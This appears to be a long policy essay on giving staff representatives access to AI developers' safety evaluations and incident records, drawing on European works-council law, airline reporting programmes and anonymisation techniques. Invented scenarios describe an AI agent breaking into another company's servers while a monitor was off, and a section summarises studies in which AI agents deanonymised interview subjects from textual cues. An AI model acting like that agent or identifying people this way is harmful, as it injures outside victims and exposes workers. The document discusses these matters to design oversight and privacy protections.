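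In July 2025 a court in Créteil ruled for the councils of two subsidiaries of the trade publisher Infopro Digital. The journalists' union SNJ reported in *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative* that the court thought generative AI was likely to affect working conditions in the press. But CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* argues that, under French law, an employer need not consult its council during a time-limited pilot if it has not yet decided to deploy the technology. Courts seem less certain about councils' right to appoint an expert than about their right to consultation, according to CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*.

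The Nanterre order concerned when the employer had to consult and did not require anyone to disclose a safety evaluation. But an employer that can't use its software until the consultation ends has good reason to answer the council's questions. French councils are entitled to precise written information and can ask a judge to order the employer to provide what is missing. They still face Jana's problem when the missing document belongs to the supplier.

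In 2024 a works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop an employer from having staff use ChatGPT, a frontier developer's product, at work. The council lost because employees used the tool in a web browser through private accounts, and the employer could not see who used it or for what. The law firm Freshfields considers the ruling narrow and expects a council to have a say where the employer can obtain usage data. The case depended on what the employer could learn about its staff, not on the safety of the model.

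### The cost of waiting

Employers object that consultation takes too long. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns that German conciliation proceedings often cause substantial delays, and that courts can suspend a system already in use. According to Freshfields' *Workplace transformation* (2026), getting the council's agreement can take from a few weeks to several months. Mondaq puts the possible delay in France at one month, or two if the council brings in an expert. All three are guides for employers, but the German government also wants to speed up the introduction of AI at work. Employers' associations and unions are expected to develop proposals.

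Unions reply that workers need a say before the decision is final. CGT Services publics (2025), a French public service union, says an employer acts unlawfully if it deploys AI before the council has given its opinion. Isabelle Schömann of ETUC says employment protections "cannot be thrown under the ‘simplification’ bulldozer".

The Nanterre case supports the unions on this point. The company announced its project more than a year before the court suspended it, so even a two-month consultation at the start would have delayed it much less. Employers have a better argument when a supplier replaces its model every few months, because the council could still be assessing one version when the next arrives. A framework agreement that specifies which documents the employer will provide for each update can reduce that problem. Freshfields reports that some French companies have already agreed with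 their councils what information to share at each stage of an AI project.

### At a frontier developer's own European office

Employees at a frontier developer's own office could get safety evaluations more easily than Jana, because their employer, or its parent company, wrote them. If staff at a Munich office elected a works council, the council's best way to get the evaluations would be through its right to information about the models the company uses internally. The company would have to tell the council about plans to have a new model work alongside staff, and provide the necessary documents. The council might hear of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview weeks before the public did. If the company also recorded how engineers used the model, it would need the council's agreement.

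The council's safety duties cover health and safety at work and environmental protection at the company's premises. They do not extend to the public, so the council would struggle to justify a request for tests of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon. It would probably have no right to join an inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face break-in, because no employee was hurt. The local company might also reply that the records were in California, which could lead to a long dispute over whether the company had to obtain them.

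German law would better protect an employee whom the company blames for an incident. She may read her personnel file and bring a council member with her. Before dismissing her, the company must also give the council its reasons and normally allow it a week to respond, or three days if the dismissal is immediate. A dismissal is void if the company skips this step. If Korbak, Balesni or Wang had worked in a Munich office with a works council, OpenAI would have had to give the council its reasons before dismissing any of them. The council can't veto a dismissal, but it could have asked for details of the alleged breaches. These protections do not cover senior executives.

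A works council member who found evidence that the company was breaking the AI Act could not simply share it with her colleagues if it contained trade secrets, but she could probably still report it to the AI Office under the EU's whistleblower rules. Unlike Tom, the imaginary server engineer, she might have the document showing why the evidence mattered.

Employees' rights to information and consultation would depend largely on where their office was. A Paris office would need 50 employees before its council had the full right to consultation. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their main EU offices in Dublin. Irish law also sets a minimum of 50 employees, and a tenth of them must normally request an information and consultation arrangement. Google has enough European staff to meet the threshold for a European Works Council, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably do not.

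## Airlines: incident data shared through union gatekeepers

A works council or union usually reads safety records that managers have already seen. US airlines can reverse that order in their flight data programmes, where a representative of the pilots' union may look up who was flying during an incident but managers may not. Airlines can also let the union help decide what happens to a pilot who reports her own mistake. Separately, NASA collects reports from anyone in aviation and publishes many of them without names. These programmes cover daily operations rather than a manufacturer's tests of a new aircraft, so they are a better precedent for AI incident records than for safety evaluations.

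### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses the measurements that an airliner records on every flight, such as speed and bank angle. The airline copies them to a computer on the ground, which flags anything outside set limits. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a guide from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, gives the example of a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on the approach to landing. Analysts can also combine data from many flights, which the FAA considers more useful than single flights for finding the causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends steeply at one airport, for example, the cause is probably the airport's procedures rather than individual pilots.

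The software hides anything that could identify the crew, including the flight and date. A gatekeeper, normally a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, can recover these details for a limited time when the monitoring team, which includes airline and pilot representatives, can't explain an event from the data alone. Nobody may contact the pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper usually makes the call. FOQA data are therefore pseudonymised inside the airline. The FAA receives only combined data, usually without the airline's name.

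Pilots' unions, and to some extent the airlines, feared that FOQA data would lead to legal action against them, according to AVweb's *FOQA*. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* says the FAA published its guide only after about ten years of discussion and rule-making with airlines and unions. FOQA is voluntary, but an airline that wants protection from FAA penalties based on the data must have its plan approved, and may first have to negotiate an agreement with its pilots' union.

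### A committee of company, union and regulator

In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a pilot, mechanic or other employee who makes a mistake or notices a hazard reports it to the programme's manager, who usually works for the airline. A committee then reviews the report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee has one member each from the company, the employees' union or group, and the FAA.

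The members decide by consensus whether to accept the report and what to do about it, for example whether the pilot needs more training. Consensus means each member can live with the decision, even if it is nobody's first choice. If they can't agree on a report about an apparent breach of the rules, the FAA member decides whether to accept it.

If the committee accepts the report and the employee completes any training it requires, the FAA takes no action against her. The company may not use the report to start or support disciplinary action, and the training should not appear in her personnel file. When the company's procedures caused the problem, the committee can recommend changes. The company may decline, but the programme's database must record why.

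The programme manager must also make the documents available to any party to the agreement that requests them, including the union. The union doesn't have to show that a document concerns pay or working conditions, which it would have to do under American labour law.

### One unstable approach

Captain Lee, an imaginary pilot, comes in to land too fast and too steeply. Pilots call this an unstable approach. She lands safely, and both programmes pick up the event.

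| Step | What happens | Who in the programme knows her name |
|---|---|---|
| FOQA: detection | The computer flags her speed and rate of descent | Nobody |
| FOQA: review | The monitoring team can't tell why she was so fast | Nobody |
| FOQA: contact | The gatekeeper agrees to call her and looks up the flight | The gatekeeper |
| FOQA: explanation | He tells the team that air traffic control had asked her to keep her speed up | The gatekeeper |
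| ASAP: report | Lee describes the approach in her own words | The programme manager |
| ASAP: circulation | The manager sends the report to the committee | The manager and the committee, unless he removes her name |
| ASAP: decision | The committee interviews her and agrees on extra training | The manager and the committee |
| ASAP: lessons | The manager publishes an account for other pilots | The same people; readers see no name |

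Her co-pilot knows too, of course, and the controller may remember the flight. Neither programme makes her anonymous to the people who were there.

If Lee had knowingly broken a regulation, the committee would normally have to exclude her report, with a narrow exception for emergencies in flight. It would also have to exclude a report of reckless conduct, which the FAA defines as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. If the committee excluded her report, its FAA member would give FAA colleagues the basic facts, such as the date, flight number and apparent breach, and they could investigate. They could not use the rest of her account as evidence, and the airline still could not use the report to discipline her.

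Her report would lose that protection if the event involved crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The FAA and the airline could then both use the whole report against her.

### Reports to NASA

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board, after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. *Secret is safe*, from the pilots' association AOPA, adds that United Airlines had reported the earlier incident, but the FAA said it didn't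 know what to do with the information.

The FAA asked NASA to run the new system because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents. The system opened in April 1976. The reporter's name goes on a strip at the top of the form. NASA can use the strip to contact her with questions, then returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove other details that could identify her, such as the airport, which appears as "ZZZ" in the published version.

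The FAA does not use pilots' reports to NASA as evidence for penalties. If it learns about the same mistake from somebody else, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported to NASA within 10 days, the breach was inadvertent, and she had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names left in.

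### Report numbers and safety

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could deal with a hazard. NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activities during critical parts of a flight.

These figures show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it prevents, which NASA concedes is unknowable. Because reporting is voluntary, the figures also can't show how often a particular mistake happens. In February 2026, mechanics sent 260 reports, while airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695. Mechanics may have sent fewer because they see fewer problems or because they trust the system less.

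The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a shared ASAP for charter operators, faced the same uncertainty in 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that winter weather, holiday traffic and better safety might explain the fall, but acknowledged that people might simply be reporting less.

An airline that runs FOQA can check this to some extent. If pilots report half as many unstable approaches as last year but the recorders show the same number, the pilots have become less willing to report, or perhaps less aware of the problem.

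The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* notes that American aviation accidents have been declining for 20 years even though people fly more, but aircraft, training and navigation also changed over that period. Airlines choose whether to run FOQA and ASAP, so those that do may already have been more careful. The case for the programmes therefore depends mostly on particular hazards that reports revealed, as the warning about the mountain could have done in 1974.

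### Pilots and mechanics who withdrew

Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that voluntary error-reporting programmes for pilots lapsed at four airlines between 2006 and 2008 in disputes between the airlines and their pilots. Delta's pilots stopped taking part in 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways followed in late 2008, when their programmes came up for renewal. According to AVweb's *Voluntary Error Reporting Dropped*, which cites the Associated Press, the complaint at American was that the company had punished pilots for accidental errors they had reported through ASAP. The pilots' union wanted stronger wording to protect them.

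In 2010 Comair's mechanics left their programme as well. Their union, which represented 530 of them, told FlightGlobal that the airline had disciplined members who filed reports. AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) quotes a union official saying the union had spent months discussing the problem with Comair and the FAA.

These accusations came from one side in a dispute. An airline may discipline an employee using information it found independently of her report, and the press accounts don't establish whether that happened. But withdrawal meant that employees gave up their protection from FAA penalties under ASAP, so the complaints were probably more than a bargaining tactic.

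Delta's pilots rejoined the Aviation Safety Action Program in early 2009 under a revised agreement. ISHN's *Delta rejoins Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) reports that the FAA urged American, US Airways and their unions to settle their differences too.

Any party can leave ASAP at any time and for any reason. This makes the programme fragile, because either side can quit during an unrelated dispute. It also lets the union stop the flow of reports if the company breaks its promise, a remedy that a single pilot lacks.

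### The courts and Comair flight 5191

An airline that promises not to punish people for their reports still can't guarantee that a court will never see them. On 27 August 2006, Comair flight 5191 lined up on the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed during take-off. The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, records 49 deaths. According to AIN (2008), lawyers suing Comair asked for its ASAP reports, hoping to show that lax safety practices had contributed to the crash.

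Comair argued that it needed a legal privilege to withhold the reports from the lawyers, and warned that ASAP would "wither and die" without one. In February 2008 the judge ordered the airline to hand them over. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that federal law protected such reports from release to the general public, but these lawyers would receive them under a confidentiality order. The judge said Comair should ask Congress or the FAA to change the rules if that endangered air safety. Claims Journal (2008) reported a warning from the pilots' side that the ruling could destroy the programme nationwide.

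In 1997, in a case about a crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida required lawyers to show a special need for ASAP reports because it saw a genuine risk that disclosure would discourage reporting. Other federal courts did not follow it. In *In re Air Crash Near Clarence Center* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York ordered Colgan Air to produce its ASAP reports after a crash that killed 50 people. The court pointed out that Congress had created a privilege for cockpit voice recordings but not for ASAP reports.

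Comair tried to keep far more than the ASAP reports secret. In a 2009 order in the Lexington case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky criticised the airline for marking every document it had produced as confidential, about 190,000 pages in all, including press releases. The court held that harm to a company's reputation is not enough to justify sealing court records. An AI developer might be just as tempted to mark everything confidential, so an access agreement should require the developer to give a reason for each restriction.

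ASAP continued after the rulings. The FAA issued new rules for it in 2020, and the Air Charter Safety Foundation's members filed 2,079 reports in 2025. Some pilots may still have withheld reports or written less in them because of the court cases, and nobody can count the reports they didn't file. Comair's programme for pilots lapsed later in 2008, but Flight Safety Foundation links that to the dispute with the airline.

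### The candour objection

AI developers can argue that engineers will be less candid in their reports if more people may read them. Aviation programmes address this risk by rewarding candour with protection from penalties, limits on discipline, removal of names, and a say for the union in how they treat its members. None of these protections involves keeping the records from the union. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes, the union's representative sees the pilot's name, but the pilot's managers do not.

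The withdrawals from ASAP are the best evidence here that punishment discourages reporting, because employees stopped taking part after their unions accused employers of breaking the bargain. The interviews with North Sea workers who hid accidents also suggest this. It is harder to tell how much the promise of protection increases reporting. AOPA notes that some people write to NASA purely out of concern for safety, while others want immunity, and the monthly totals don't distinguish between them.

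There is much less evidence that people become guarded because a staff representative reads the reports, and none of the disputes seems to have begun that way. The candour objection is therefore a good reason to restrict what managers and regulators may do with an incident record, but a weak reason to hide it from a representative whom the staff chose and who must keep it confidential.

### What an AI developer would have to change

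NASA runs a reporting system for American railways similar to its aviation one, and says that healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed their own. An AI developer would find ASAP harder to copy, because no AI regulator sits on a company's incident committee.

The FAA gives up some of its own power to punish, and it decides cases when the company and union disagree. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious AI incidents but does neither. AI engineers need no licence, so they have less to fear from a regulator than pilots do and mainly need a binding promise from their employer not to punish them. An outside evaluator such as METR could take the FAA's place if both staff and managers agreed to the choice. A regulator could still encourage openness by reducing penalties for companies that disclose and promptly correct their own breaches,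 as the FAA does for airlines.

Most AI laboratories have no union, but ASAP doesn't strictly require one. The committee can include a representative of an employee group, and AI staff could elect that person. Managers should not choose the representative, because a committee that discusses retraining or discipline might then fall under the American ban on employer-dominated organisations. The representative would also need protection from dismissal. Employees without a union would find it harder than the pilots did to threaten to withdraw, so they should ask for an outside arbitrator.

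Removing names from reports works less well in a small AI team than at an airline with thousands of flights. Pooling reports from several companies, as the charter operators do, would help only a little, because there are few frontier developers and the description of a model may reveal which one built it. ASAP suits these conditions better than the NASA system because it can protect people whose names the committee knows.

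FOQA could be a model for handling the logs of AI agents. When an agent contacted an outside server, a developer's software could flag the event but hide the name of the employee who had started the agent. An elected gatekeeper would then ask her what instructions she had given. Airlines may collect flight data only every few days, long after the aircraft has landed, but an agent may still be running when the software flags it. The security team would need to reach the employee at once. In an emergency, the team could look up her name, as long as the system recorded the lookup and notified the gatekeeper.

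ASAP excludes reports that appear to involve criminal activity. An AI developer that copied this rule word for word might exclude a report about an agent that broke into another company's servers, which is the sort of incident the committee most needs to understand. The rule should instead depend on what the operator did and knew. The committee should exclude a report from Dana Ruiz, the imaginary engineer, if she told the agent to break in or ignored an obvious warning, but accept it if she gave the agent an ordinary task and could not have foreseen the attack.

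Several people may have contributed to such an incident. One wrote the instructions, another set the agent's permissions, and Ruiz turned off the monitor. Under ASAP, if a report implicates a colleague, the committee can invite her to submit her own report, and she gets the same protection if the committee accepts it. This would stop the first person to report from shifting all the blame onto the others.

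ASAP's limit on discipline would be too weak for an AI developer. It lets an airline punish a pilot using evidence from outside the pilot's report. A developer could usually find such evidence, because it can log almost everything its staff do on company systems. An ASAP-style rule would not have prevented the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, because OpenAI says its own investigation found the breaches. The waiver for people who report to NASA is a better model, because it applies even when the FAA learns about the mistake from another source. An AI developer could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within 10 days, however the company found out.

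## Can incident records be made anonymous inside a small company?

Deleting a name from an incident record hides the person's identity only if several other people could have done what the record describes. At an AI developer, only a few engineers may be able to turn off a particular monitor. The company can often hide such an engineer's identity from strangers, but hiding it from her colleagues would usually mean removing so much detail that the record no longer explained the incident.

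### Sixty people in thirty combinations

Suppose a developer has a safety group of 60 people, spread evenly over five teams, three grades and two sites. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, with two people in each. An incident record leaves out Dana Ruiz's name but describes her as a senior engineer on the safeguards team in London, so it could refer to either of two people. If the record also gives the date, and only she was working that night, a reader can identify her. Naming a tool that only she uses would also identify her.

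If the company removes the grade and the site, the reader knows only the team, which has 12 members. Computer scientists call this protection k-anonymity. Data are k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in them fits at least k people. Here, removing the grade and site raises k from 2 to 12.

An identifying detail is anything the reader could also learn elsewhere, such as a job title or a shift. The company has to guess what readers know, and if it forgets that everybody can see the shift rota, it will overestimate k. Real groups also vary in size, and k is the size of the smallest one. If London had only one senior safeguards engineer, k would be 1, however many people shared the other combinations.

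Even a large k doesn't protect people when everyone in the group shares the sensitive fact. If the company announces that it gave written warnings to all 12 members of the safeguards team, anyone who knows that Dana is on the team knows that Dana received one. Eleven warnings would be little better, because an outsider who assumed that Dana had received one would probably be right, and the one colleague without a warning would know that all the others had one. The company could report on two teams together, but then a representative couldn't see that all the warnings went to one team.

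### Subtraction and random noise

Totals can also expose people. In May the company reports that it has disciplined four of the 60 for turning off monitors. Dana leaves in June, and the next report gives three out of 59. If nothing else has changed, anyone who noticed her leaving can work out that she was one of the four. Withholding small numbers doesn't always prevent this. If the company withholds the safeguards team's figure but publishes a total of 14 and figures for the other four teams that add up to 13, readers can work out that the missing figure is one.

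Differential privacy limits what a reader can learn by subtraction. It requires the company to add randomness, so that including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. That factor is e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε (epsilon) is 1. The company chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy.

For a count, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number that is most likely to be near zero and becomes exponentially less likely further away. The spread depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person could change the count:

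scale = sensitivity ÷ ε, and standard deviation = √2 × scale

Suppose the true count is three incidents and each person can account for at most one of them. The sensitivity is then 1, and if ε is also 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published figure will be within one of the true count about 63 per cent of the time, and more than two away about 14 per cent of the time. Dana's departure would be much harder to interpret, because the true totals of four and three might be published as 3.2 and 4.1.

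The noise would make little difference to a count of 300 but would badly distort a count of three. If incidents doubled from three to six, the published figures would have about a 6 per cent chance of showing a fall. If one engineer could be involved in three incidents, the sensitivity would be 3 and the standard deviation about 4.2, which is more than the count of three. Repeated reports about the same people also weaken the privacy guarantee, because two reports with an ε of 1 give a combined ε of 2.

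The method might work for a state that pools reports from many companies, as California will do to produce its anonymised summaries. It is much less useful to a representative in a 60-person group who wants to know why the monitor was off.

### Identifying people from what they write

The explanation in an incident record is mostly prose, which used to be harder to trace to a person than a table. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. Such attacks needed structured data or a skilled investigator, but language models can now do much of the investigator's work.

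In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned published work and had a model search the web for it. The model found the work in six cases, and each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A match sometimes narrowed the search only to a group of authors, though a match to a thesis would identify one person. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

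Ko, Jeong and colleagues also confirmed six cases in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), though they could not tell whether these were the same people. Their AI agent used project timelines and people's roles to rule out candidates, and an incident record normally contains both. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of the 33 scientists they tried. But nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the correct identities, so all three teams had to judge their own matches.

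Tests with known answers suggest that people can be identified from anonymized text. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. Working from a summary of each person's posts, an AI agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link their own profiles are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

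Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, then asked AI models to name the person behind each. The best of 15 combinations of model and settings named the right person about 48 per cent of the time. Three models that anyone can download did so between 15 and 28 per cent of the time without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

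Wen and Li also tested several ways of protecting the text, using 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Masking names, places and similar details with standard software cut the models' average success rate from 75 to 62 per cent, but at least one model could still identify the person in 85 per cent of the interviews. Replacing true details with false ones reduced the average to 34 per cent, but would make an incident record worthless. A more promising approach used a small model, trained on earlier attacks, to find the most revealing phrases. Deleting these phrases, which made up under 3 per cent of the text, reduced the average to 35 per cent, but in an incident record the revealing phrase may be the one that explains the cause.

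None of these studies used incident records. Their subjects had left public traces, but an engineer's night shift leaves almost none, so a stranger with a leaked log would probably do worse at identifying people. Someone inside the company could do better, because the rota, code history and chat messages contain traces of the shift. A manager could give all of these to the company's own model and ask which of only 60 people was "Engineer 14". Lermen and colleagues point out that fewer candidates make a match easier, and that with two candidates a random guess is right half the time.

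A wrong guess can also do harm. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes had the right name in their search results but named somebody else. In a team of 12, that mistake could start a rumour about an innocent colleague.

### What colleagues already know

Colleagues may already remember the clues to who was involved in an incident that a stranger would have to look for, such as who was on shift, who uses which tool and who looked upset the next morning. A company can check what is on the web before it releases a record, but it can't check what 59 people remember.

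A colleague who recognises Dana from one detail in the record also learns everything else in it. Suppose her teammates already know that she turned off the monitor, but not that she was taking medication that made her drowsy or that her manager had called her careless. Deleting only her name would protect her very little. Removing the medication and the manager's remark would protect her more, even if her name stayed in. The company should therefore decide what to delete partly by asking what her colleagues would learn from each detail.

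Managers can usually identify everyone in the record because they commissioned it. To be protected from them, Dana needs either limits on how they may use the record or a system that keeps Dana's name from them, such as the union gatekeeper that airlines use.

### What the law counts as anonymous

The Australian Capital Territory's work health and safety law forbids an employer to give a safety representative personal or medical information about a worker without the worker's consent. The exception is information in a form that does not identify the worker and "could not reasonably be expected to lead to the identification of the worker". A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $50,000. The law, which the legal database AustLII reproduces, is the territory's version of Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Bill* (2025), a national template with no legal effect by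 itself.

The wording doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. But the reader is a representative who may sit next to Dana, so a record that listed her team, grade and shift would probably fail the test. An employer that fears the fine may delete more than it needs to. Dana could solve the problem by consenting to disclosure, as the applicants in *Detroit Edison* could for their test scores, but a manager named in the same file might refuse.

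Victoria's rule is narrower and covers only medical information, according to *Privacy legislation*, a guide from VTHC, the state's union federation. Under it, the employer would need Dana's consent to tell a representative about her medication, but not to say that she turned off the monitor.

The EU's test depends on who receives the data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments about compensation from former shareholders and creditors. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the Board replaced their names with random codes and kept the only key. The Board shared the coded data with its contractor Deloitte, which it had not listed as a recipient.

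The Court of Justice ruled on the case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. Coded data may or may not be personal data, depending on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The same coded incident record could therefore be anonymous to an outside expert in another country but personal data to a representative on Dana's team. The company could still show the representative the record, but it would have to follow data protection law.

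Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the court also held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. A statement such as "I thought it was another false alarm" would therefore be information about Dana as well as about the monitor. The paper also reports that the duty to disclose who will receive people's data depends on what the organisation knows when it collects the data. A developer that holds the key should therefore tell engineers, before it takes their statements, that representatives may read them. The court applied the data rules for EU institutions, but A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* notes that these closely follow the GDPR, which covers companies.

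### The American dispute over online injury reports

In the United States, OSHA considered similar risks twice within a few years and reached opposite conclusions. In 2016 it ordered workplaces with at least 250 employees to send it their injury logs and individual injury reports online every year, and it planned to publish some of this information. Industry groups sued, and OSHA abandoned the requirement before collecting any of these records.

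OSHA's *Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2019) explains that a job title, a place and a description of an injury could together identify a worker, especially in a small town. Software could not reliably remove every identifying detail, and OSHA expected more than 775,000 forms, too many to check by hand. It thought access should be limited to people with a "need to know", including workers and their representatives. A federal court ruled in 2021 that OSHA was entitled to change its position.

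OSHA changed its reporting rule again in *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023), which required reports from workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain dangerous industries. OSHA did not collect names, and it promised not to publish age, gender, date of hire or details of hospital treatment. It would use software to remove other direct identifiers and check some records by hand. In one comparison of such programs, the most accurate found at least 97 per cent of names, ages and addresses. But a trade association objected that software could not recognise every clue, such as an injury to a woman at a plant where "only one woman works".

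OSHA accepted that a small risk remained but thought the safety benefits outweighed it. It had released redacted forms on request for more than a decade, and only one commenter claimed to know of workers being identified by outsiders from its data. The federal mine safety agency had published similar reports, including near misses, since 1999 without known harm. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because people recognised by a neighbour or employer may never find out or complain. It also predates the 2026 studies of AI agents.

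Both rules left workers' own access to the forms unchanged. OSHA chose the 100-employee threshold partly to protect identities, and thought that in workplaces of that size hardly anyone except colleagues would recognise a case. Colleagues could already see the log, so publication would not make them more likely to recognise someone. In the 2022 comments on the second rule, nearly all those who worried about employees' privacy were employers or their representatives, while unions thought the safeguards were adequate. The dispute helps in deciding what to publish, but it gives an AI developer little reason to keep incident records from staff representatives.

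### Other people in the file

An AI incident record can also expose people outside the company. A transcript of attempted misuse contains the user's words and perhaps details of her job or health. There may be more public information about her than about an engineer on a night shift, which would make her easier to trace with the methods that Lermen and colleagues tested. If an agent broke into another company, the record may contain the victims' messages or passwords. In the 2019 rule, OSHA mentioned a similar concern about patients who appear in reports of injuries to hospital staff. A staff representative rarely needs to know who these people are, so the company can usually remove details that identify them without weakening the representative's review.

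The person who reported the incident is harder to hide. Even if the record doesn't mention her, it may include something that only she saw. A witness may also criticise a manager or admit to breaking a rule when speaking to an incident investigator, and her teammates may later recognise her account. Li found similar comments in the scientists' interviews, including some that could damage their relations with colleagues and some that might reveal breaches of policy.

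People who read the records can expose themselves too. A company has good reason to log who opens a sensitive file, because the log can help trace a leak. But suppose Tom, the imaginary server engineer, opens the record of a monitoring failure on Monday, and the state Attorney General asks the company about it on Friday. A manager who sees the access log will suspect Tom, even if he reported the failure anonymously. If Tom expects this, he may not open the file.

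A representative who reads for the whole group reduces the problem, because the log shows only her name. The company could also send everyone a summary automatically, so that receiving it wouldn't reveal who was worried. For more sensitive files, it could keep the log but let only the security team search it, for a stated reason, and record each search. Staff would still have to trust the security team, so the representative should be able to check those searches.

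### One incident in three versions

The invented record below describes the night Dana turned off the monitor.

| Version | Record | What a representative can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | "At 22:40 on 3 March, Dana Ruiz (safeguards, senior, London) turned off the message monitor after repeated false alarms. Her manager, Owen Hart, had approved this by phone. It was her third night shift in a row. At 23:15 an agent sent 14 messages to another company. Lena Fox reported it at 07:10 and turned the monitor back on at 07:30." | Whether Hart gave his approval, whether the rota matches the record, and whether the company treated Ruiz fairly. She can interview everyone involved. |
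| Pseudonymised | "In early March, Engineer 14 turned off a monitor after repeated false alarms. Manager 3 had approved this. It was the engineer's third night shift in a row. About half an hour later, an agent sent messages to another company. The monitor was off for nearly nine hours." | Whether tiredness and false alarms contributed, how long the danger lasted, and whether Manager 3 approved similar shortcuts before. She can't ask the engineer for her side unless someone with the key puts them in touch. |
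| Aggregate | "January to June: four monitoring failures, three of them on night shifts." | Whether failures are becoming more common and whether they happen mostly at night. She can't check the causes or whether the company fixed them. |

The pseudonymised version keeps most of the explanation, but Dana's teammates will probably recognise her. Once they do, they can identify her in every other entry that mentions Engineer 14. The company could use new codes for each incident, but the representative could not then see that the same manager kept approving shortcuts. It could instead change the engineers' codes each time and keep the managers' codes constant, since a manager's repeated decisions are more likely than an engineer's to reveal a fault in how the company works.

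Before releasing the coded version, the company could ask someone on another team, or an AI model given the shift rota, to identify Engineer 14 from the record. If either correctly names Dana, the company should restrict the record as carefully as if it contained her name.
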